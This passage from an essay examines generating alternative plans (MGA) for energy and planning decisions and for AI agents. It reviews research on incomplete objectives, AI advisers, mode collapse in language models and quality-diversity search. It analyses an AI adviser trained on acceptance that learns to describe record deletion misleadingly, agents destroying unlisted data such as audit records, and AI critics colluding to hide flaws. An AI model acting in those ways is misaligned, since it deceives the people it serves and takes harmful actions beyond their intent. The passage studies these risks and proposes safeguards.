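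**Interviews about priorities.** Twelve of the 16 people returned, and two of them answered jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. The utility companies did not take part in this round. The researchers asked how much each measure mattered and whether good performance on one could make up for bad performance on another. A formula then scored all 691 plans for each person:

> score = (Σ wⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ)

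Here vⱼ is the plan's performance on measure j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight the person gives it. If γ is 1, the score is an ordinary weighted average. Most people rejected the idea that a strength could fully offset a weakness, so the researchers set γ to 0.2, which penalizes weaknesses. With two equally weighted measures, a plan that performs at 0.5 on each measure scores 0.5 whether γ is 1 or 0.2. A plan that performs at 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other scores 0.5 when γ is 1, but 0.34 when γ is 0.2.

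This answer is a reason to doubt the Portuguese measure of compromise, which adds up the scores, so a plan can fail one group and still score well by pleasing the others. If people in Portugal think like those in Bochum, some of the 49 compromise plans would be unacceptable to someone.

The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for the 11 stakeholders, and it was in the top tenth for only three of them. Bergup and colleagues conclude that people seem willing to pay more for other benefits. The ranks probably overstate how much better the alternatives are, because many plans had nearly the same score. A plan in 50th place may be almost as good as the winner, and adding near-copies of the winner to the list would lower that plan's rank further.

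The study also did not test whether people recognize a better plan, because a formula ranked the plans. The interviews suggest why recognition might matter, though. One stakeholder declined to weight the environmental measures, explaining that long experience in the field made it hard to state general preferences. That person might have found it easier to compare two actual plans. Another stakeholder gave no weight to having diverse energy sources because more technologies would need more staff, and so was already thinking about what a plan would involve in practice.

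### Who controls the short list

One objection to MGA is that whoever picks the short list can steer the choice. An official who wants the town to build plan A could show the council only A and plan C, which is worse than A on cost, pollution and displacement. Both plans are within the town's limits and every number is correct, but the council will choose A. It might have chosen B, which displaces only two households, if B had been on the list.

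The analyst can have the same effect without intending to. In the Bochum study, searches based on people's goals gave a wider range of results than the ordinary search on four measures: investment costs, staffing, technical difficulty and space on campus. A stakeholder who cared about space would have seen less choice with the ordinary search. Some of this difference may have other causes, though. The goal-based searches produced about 560 of the plans and the ordinary search only 130. For those four measures, the goal-based searches also varied how much equipment to build, whereas the ordinary search varied only how much energy each technology produced.

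The order in which people see the plans may matter too. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* describes a test of three designs for a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. It found that such a tool's design can greatly affect how well people guard against the computer's mistakes, and it drew attention to recommendations that appear early, while people are still thinking through the problem. MGA studies usually present the cheapest plan first and call it the optimum, which people could easily take as a recommendation. An analyst could instead show the plans and their costs in random order, without calling any of them the optimum.

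Defenders of MGA can rightly reply that a single recommendation gives the analyst even more control, because the council has nothing to compare it with. But a list can be more misleading in one respect, because people who receive five plans may believe they have seen all the possibilities, while people who receive one know that somebody chose it for them. The same risk arises when an AI system decides which options to show.

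A better reply is that other people can check the list. Anyone who suspects that it leaves something out can describe the missing plan, such as one with nothing on the riverfront, and ask the analyst to run the model again to look for it. The analyst can also group the plans in several ways and show any plan that appears on one short list but not another. These checks work only if the model is open and the critics have time and technical help, which a developer is more likely to have than a tenant.

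### Whether options deepen disagreements

Several options could also make a dispute harder to settle. If the town has only plan A, residents can argue about how to improve it, but with five plans, each group may pick a favorite and treat any other choice as a defeat.

The Bochum results may support this worry only weakly. None of the 691 plans was in the top tenth for all 11 stakeholders, but that is a very strict test. If the 11 rankings were unrelated, a given plan would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of passing, so stakeholders could agree a good deal and still have no plan that they all ranked in the top tenth. Many plans also had similar scores, so a stakeholder might lose very little by accepting one from outside the top tenth. It would be more useful to ask which plans each stakeholder would find acceptable.

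In the same rankings, every plan in anyone's top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data center at full capacity. People mainly disagreed about whether to supply the rest of the heat with electric heat pumps or by burning wood pellets and other biological fuels. Two stakeholders who worried about changing energy prices wanted less dependence on electricity. Another cared most about keeping investment low and favored boilers that burn biomethane, a gas made from biological material. These divisions did not match institutional groups, so a negotiation between the administration and the students would have missed them.

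The university could therefore start on the geothermal plant while people keep arguing about boilers, provided the analyst first checks that building it does not rule out either side's preferred way of supplying the remaining heat. A single recommendation would not have shown that the geothermal plant was uncontroversial.

Some disagreements will remain however many plans are listed, because people want different things. Bergup and colleagues suggest a workshop where all the stakeholders discuss the trade-offs and look for compromises. The 11 sets of preferences came from separate interviews, so they do not show whether people would agree more or less after seeing one another's favorite plans.

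## AI systems that offer options instead of one answer

MGA was developed for models in which an analyst had written every constraint as a formula. AI systems now make plans from requests in ordinary language, which usually leave out even more of what matters. For example, someone who asks an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself) to make a website cheaper to run won't list everything the site must still do. AI safety researchers have studied what happens when a capable system pursues an incomplete goal, and one of their proposals resembles Brill's in that the system suggests options and people choose among them.

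### Optimizing an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot an incomplete goal. The world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each, but they compete for limited resources, so more of one leaves less room for the others. The robot's goal, called a proxy, counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

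The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer values the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, because these are easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that diversity and well-being start high, so suppose those two start at 7, the other two start at 1, and none of the four can fall below zero.

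| State | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Best total within 10% of the highest proxy | 6.36 | 3.08 | 12.7 | 18.9 |

Optimization helps the designer at first but eventually leaves them worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern for every pair of attributes they could include in the proxy.

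The last row applies MGA's cost allowance to their example. Giving up 10 percent of the proxy raises the total from 14.1 to 18.9, and giving up only 1 percent brings it almost back to 16. The gain is large because the limit is curved. Lowering revenue and quality by 10 percent frees 19 of the 100 units, which raise diversity and well-being a lot because both start at zero. A linear model has no curved limit, so a small allowance may raise the total much less. The allowance also doesn't identify the better state, because some states within 10 percent of the highest proxy waste the 19 units and have the same proxy value as the one in the table.

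In this example, the designer loses only 2 points compared with the start, because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It applies when any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under that condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

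The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete, but sometimes they don't. For example, a tastier diet may cost no more than a bland one, in which case a robot that minimizes cost has no reason to make the food taste worse. The theorem also doesn't cover how soon the harm begins, and a weak optimizer may stop while it is still doing good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown. In the second, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy each time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough between checks, and always works on the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. If the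 robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

When an AI system offers a list of options, a person can check the plans before anything happens instead of afterward. This is also easier for the person, who has to recognize a good plan but does not have to work out in advance which attributes matter most.

### Drexler's advisers

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that even extremely capable AI could take the form of many services with limited tasks, instead of one agent that pursues a goal in the world. One such service is advice. Drexler reasons that a system good enough to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options and leave the decision to people.

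Drexler wants AI advisers to offer several options because people's preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent formula, a reason close to Brill's. The adviser should therefore explain options that combine costs, benefits and risks in different ways. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand AI systems fast decisions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading in financial markets. But strategic decisions leave time to think, and a leader in a hurry could still scan the options and choose quickly.

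Unlike MGA, Drexler's proposal would judge the options by Pareto criteria, which discard dominated options. That rule would have removed the town's plan B unless somebody had already listed displaced households as a concern. An adviser meant to help with unlisted concerns also needs to keep some options that look slightly worse.

### Four conditions

MGA's reasoning carries over to an AI system if four conditions hold:

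1. The system has a score with a meaningful "good enough" level.
2. The measure of difference between options reflects what people care about.
3. The person choosing can see the feature that the goal omits.
4. Whatever generates the options does not steer the choice.

An invented example shows what each one requires. A company spends $100,000 a month on a web service and tells an AI agent to cut the cost without slowing the site down. Nobody mentions that auditors will need the old payment records next year. The cheapest plan runs fewer servers and deletes the records. With a 10 percent allowance, the limit is $66,000 and the agent could offer these plans:

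| Plan | Monthly cost | Old payment records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records by command | $60,000 | Gone |
| Set records to expire after 90 days | $60,200 | Gone |
| Move the records to slow storage | $61,000 | Kept |
| Keep the records and switch off servers at night | $65,500 | Kept |

#### A level that is good enough

Dollars meet the first condition. The manager can decide whether an extra $1,000 a month is acceptable without knowing yet what it would buy.

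Many AI systems have no such unit. Developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Nobody knows what it means for a plan to score 10 percent below the best one. Reward models may also be least reliable when comparing plans of similar quality, which are the plans that an allowance admits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings considerably less well among answers that people had rated about equally good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since any imperfect score correlates less with ratings that hardly vary. But a company that used such a score as its limit would still admit and exclude plans partly at random.

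Pass-or-fail checks are an alternative. If the agent writes software, for example, every version that passes the company's tests can count as good enough. But the tests, like any other model, leave things out.

#### Differences that matter

The first two plans in the table show how the second condition can fail. One is a database command and the other is an expiry rule, so their descriptions share few words, but both plans remove the same records.

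Researchers usually compare texts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) warns that embeddings also pick up differences in style, and that many methods for increasing diversity produce differently worded answers with similar reasoning. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses this problem in mathematics. It prompts a model for truly distinct approaches, each with one line on what sets it apart, and uses a second model to judge whether the approaches rest on different mechanisms.

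The company can compare an agent's plans more directly by running each one on a copy of the service and listing which data, servers and suppliers change. The listed items work like MGA's decision variables. The deletion command and the expiry rule would then count as nearly the same plan, and moving the records to slow storage would count as a different one. Somebody must still choose what to list, and a list that covered only servers would make the first three plans look identical.

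#### Seeing what the goal omits

A manager who reads "retention set to 90 days" may not think of the auditors. The finance director probably would, so the third condition depends on who sees the list as well as on what is in it. A column showing what happens to each kind of data would help both of them. If they see "gone" in one row and "kept" in the next, they may ask about the difference, which they might not have thought to do with a single plan.

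Some evidence suggests that people work out what they want by looking at proposals. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting scheduler that combines a language model with an optimizer. Users state their preferences in words and revise them after inspecting the proposed schedules. This shows that the process is workable, but not how often people notice a serious omission.

Experiments on AI advice have mostly studied simpler choices. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 British adults judged whether a text contained a certain theme. Some had no help, and others received an AI recommendation with or without an explanation. Another group received a recommendation and could also explore alternative readings, while the last group explored the evidence without a recommendation. The main result, given in the title, suggests that the form of help affected which answer people favored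 more than how well they judged. If so, exploring alternatives is not necessarily better than taking advice. But each question had a right answer and only two possible replies, so the result is weak evidence about choosing among plans.

A test of the third condition needs options with known flaws. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students receive eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four sound and four deliberately flawed, and some must justify each decision in writing. The same design with whole plans, one of which destroyed something valuable, would measure how often people pick the better plan, which is the number the council's case depended on.

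#### Keeping the choice free

Drexler has a precise account of how an adviser could come to steer people. Suppose developers train the agent to maximize the savings that actually result from its advice. The expected result is the chance that the manager accepts a plan, multiplied by what the plan saves:

| Plan and description | Chance of acceptance | Saving if accepted | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
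| Deletion, described plainly | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Deletion, described as "storage cleanup" | 80% | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Slow storage, described plainly | 80% | $39,000 | $31,200 |

This kind of training favors the misleading description. Drexler's solution is to optimize the saving on the condition that the manager accepts (the third column). Deletion then scores $40,000 whether the agent describes it plainly or with a euphemism.

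That removes the reward for misleading the manager, but it doesn't reward clarity, and deletion still scores higher than slow storage. Drexler accepts that avoiding harmful options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also expects competition to work against honest advice, because if developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing adviser may beat the most useful one.

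Steering is hard to detect when several choices are reasonable. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) argues that in such decisions, moving toward the AI's recommendation is not in itself an improvement. One practical check is to shuffle the list of options. If people choose different plans when the order changes, the presentation is influencing their choice.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) made a similar comparison, using more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people. Everyone could see all 150 options, in random order, in an order set by ChatGPT, or in an order ChatGPT had personalized. The researchers also had AI agents choose on people's behalf, and concluded that using such agents makes choices less distinctive and less diverse. Planning a sewage system is far more consequential than choosing a film, but an agent that favors popular options could narrow the range of plans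 in the same way before anyone sees them.

### Do language models produce different options?

An MGA search makes the solver look for plans that differ from earlier ones, but a language model asked the same question several times has no such constraint. It draws each word from a probability distribution, so its answers differ only if that distribution is spread out.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They asked each model each question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness, and measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings. The full study covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages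 from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company returned exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 is a poor threshold because answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Real repetition probably explains much of the remaining gap, but the gap is smaller than the original comparison suggested. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same questions would be.

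Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. Many other comparisons appeared, largely because some models offered several metaphors in one answer. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used a river. At that rate, there is about a 45 percent chance that five answers drawn at random would all use a river.

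Time is one of the less varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. The result still matters for anyone who wants options, because a manager who asks five times for a way to cut costs could get the same idea each time in different words.

Requests for practical advice may be a better guide to plans than metaphors are. *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* took 106 posts from a Reddit advice forum and asked three small language models to suggest what the person could do. The models proposed distinct alternatives, including some that were missing from the Reddit replies. This is encouraging, though the comparison covered only the replies each post happened to attract. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues (2026) describe how a scholar looking for a research topic at first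 gets more ideas from a model than anyone would have alone, but later loses that advantage.

### Why answers converge

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further on people's preferences among its answers. This preference training seems to cause much of the narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems from one family of open models at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4 percent on the paper's scale, and the score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers and to 10.8 percent after training on preferences.

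Zhang and colleagues trace the cause to the people who rate the answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. They write the reward for an answer as

> reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer in the base model)

A positive α means that typical answers earn extra reward. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The best model under these rules gives each answer a probability proportional to

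> (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two plans are equally good, their probabilities differ only because of the first factor. Suppose the base model suggests deletion 60 percent of the time and slow storage 40 percent of the time. With γ equal to 5, the trained model suggests deletion 88 percent of the time, although nobody rated deletion better. The bias therefore acts as a tiebreaker between nearly equal plans, which is the situation MGA is for.

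The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct. Raters judged the more typical answer more helpful, which gave an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a typical answer may also be clearer, and clarity is a fair reason to call it helpful.

A narrow range of answers is sometimes appropriate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after preference training, a model's answers all mean the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test. But a factual question may need only one answer. Models can also spread their answers too widely, a problem that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) addresses along with repetition.

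### Asking for variety

The cheapest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues go a step further and ask for five answers together with the probability of each. They call this verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it raised their diversity measure to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level when the model gave one answer at a time. People who compared pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), saw smaller differences:

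| Task | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of asking for probabilities. It compared the original prompt for verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. After 100 answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o had covered 93 percent of the correct ones with the plain request and 78 percent with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent.

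Lists help because a model can write down a range of answers that it would not produce if asked for one at a time, a contrast stated in the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). A company could therefore ask the agent for a long list of cost-cutting measures and use a random-number generator to choose which ones to develop into plans.

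Other prompts change the wording of answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including one that asked the model to consider what most language models would say and then do something else. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4 with the best prompts, and that change could easily be due to chance.

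A stricter request, based on Hop, Skip and Jump, would show the agent every measure used in earlier plans and ask for a plan within $66,000 that uses as few of them as possible. *Beyond One Path* (2026) similarly tells agents to find a different solution in each trial of simulated puzzles that have several. Unlike with a solver, nothing guarantees that the agent's plan has the least overlap, or even that it stays within the limit, so other software has to check the cost.

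Developers can also train models to give more varied answers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that trained models still return to the same few kinds of answer, and introduces a training method that lets users request different kinds. Variety also helps developers during training, because a model that learns by trial and error stops improving when all its attempts are alike and it gets feedback on only one approach.

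### Quality-diversity search

Computer scientists have a separate family of methods for finding varied solutions, called quality-diversity search. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, it works like this:

1. Choose a few features and divide them into ranges, which makes a grid of cells.
2. Put some starting solutions into the cells that match their features.
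3. Pick a solution from the grid and change it slightly.
4. Find the new solution's cell and compute its score.
5. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the solution already there.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

The result is a grid with the best solution found for each combination of features. The method only needs a way to change, classify and score a solution, so it suits programs and text better than a linear solver, which needs equations. *DéjàQ* uses the method to evolve mathematics problems for training a language model, and the grid keeps the problems varied. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses it to preserve varied solutions while a language model learns by trial and error, and *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses it to build up a robot's skills.

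In these applications, a machine learns from the variety. MGA produces variety for people, who may prefer a plan for reasons that *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) describes as hard to express mathematically. The search also differs, which matters in the web service example. Suppose the grid's two features are the number of servers and the choice of supplier. Keeping the old records in slow storage adds $1,000 a month for any combination of the two. In every cell, a version that deletes the records is cheaper, so it replaces the version that keeps them. The finished grid would show many combinations of servers and suppliers, but no version that keeps the records.

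MAP-Elites optimizes the score within every cell, which drives anything outside the score and the features to its minimum, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result repeats in each cell. MGA only requires a plan to stay within the limit, so a plan that keeps the records remains eligible at $61,000, though the search may not return it. MAP-Elites also keeps the best plan in each cell even if that plan costs twice as much as the optimum, so a person using the grid would want to remove the expensive ones.

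Adding what happens to the records as a third feature would solve the problem in this example, but somebody would have to think of it first.

### Combining language models with optimizers

When an optimization model of the problem exists, a language model can translate between people and a solver that generates the alternatives through an MGA search. *ParetoChat* describes a 2026 system that turns users' requests into changes to an optimization model and reuses earlier solutions to solve the new version faster. It was tested on supply chains and university exam timetables. A council member could use a similar system to ask for sewage plans that leave the riverfront alone. The solver would guarantee that the plans met the cost limit in the revised optimization model, but the answer could still be wrong if the language model had mistranslated the request.

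No work seems to combine MGA and language models directly yet. The nearest is *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (2026), which varies the model instead of the plan. A language model reads a description of a problem and writes many candidate optimization models. A judge, which can be the same language model, ranks them. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarizes research, the method adds candidates to a portfolio until their combined probability of being generated reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent. The portfolio is then sure to contain a good model if either the generator or the judge matches the person's preferences. The person reviews the portfolio before committing to a model.

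This method addresses omitted objectives earlier than MGA does, because one candidate formulation may include a goal that another leaves out. For example, one formulation of the web service problem might require the company to keep its financial records. But the method has no step that makes the candidates differ. If the language model writes the same formulation 95 percent of the time and the judge ranks it first, the portfolio contains only that formulation.

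### When every option has the same flaw

The most serious objection to relying on AI-generated options is that all of them may share one hidden flaw. If every plan deletes the records, the manager won't prevent the loss by comparing costs and suppliers. The list may even make the loss more likely, because no plan stands out from the others.

Adding more options protects only against flaws that arise independently in each one. Suppose each plan has a 30 percent chance of destroying something important. If those chances are independent, all five plans on a list will be flawed about 0.2 percent of the time. But if, in one case out of ten, the agent has a blind spot that puts the same flaw in every plan it proposes, such as having learned to treat old records as clutter, the chance that the whole list is flawed is at least 10 percent, however long the list is.

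The score can also cause every option to share a flaw. If keeping the records cost $8,000 a month and slow storage did not exist, no plan that kept all of them would fit under $66,000. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a system should pursue a goal worth M, but its proxy reward also gives M/20 for being at a step along the way. Moving on to the goal commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state, so staying at the step yields a higher average reward. Any behavior within 10 percent of that average must spend roughly nine-tenths of its time at the step. No near-optimal option therefore pursues the goal, and one that does would qualify only under a much larger allowance.

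A single recommendation from the same system would also have the flaw, but that doesn't make the list safe.

Using several AI systems is a more constructive reply. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) suggests pooling product ideas from several companies' models, partly because people who generate ideas independently rarely duplicate one another. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models, because their training overlaps. The similarities they measured between models support the warning, even if embeddings exaggerate them. The product study also considers having AI propose solutions to problems that people have identified, which brings in information the models may lack. The company could ask its finance, legal and security staff to each name one thing that must not change, and give their answers to the agent before it starts planning.

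Drexler proposes that AI systems search each proposal for risks, failure modes and perverse consequences, and report what they find to users and regulators. He also argues that separate systems would have difficulty colluding to hide a problem. However, systems trained on similar data can miss the same problem without colluding. An AI critic works best when its task differs from the planner's. For example, it could only list everything that would no longer exist after the plan was carried out, without judging what matters.

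The list can also include a plan that changes as little as possible, an idea borrowed from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. This gives some protection even for concerns that nobody has named. The company's current system keeps the records because somebody once had a reason to keep them, and a plan that only switches off idle servers preserves that decision even if nobody remembers it. The agent should show this plan even if it costs more than the $66,000 limit. The plan doesn't protect against flaws that the current system already has.

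Finally, the company can carry out the chosen plan in steps it can reverse. For example, it could block access to the records for three months before deleting them, to see whether anyone complains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy also depends on the principle that the world should not change faster than people can react. But the auditors come next year, so the company could hear no complaints in those three months and still delete records the auditors need.
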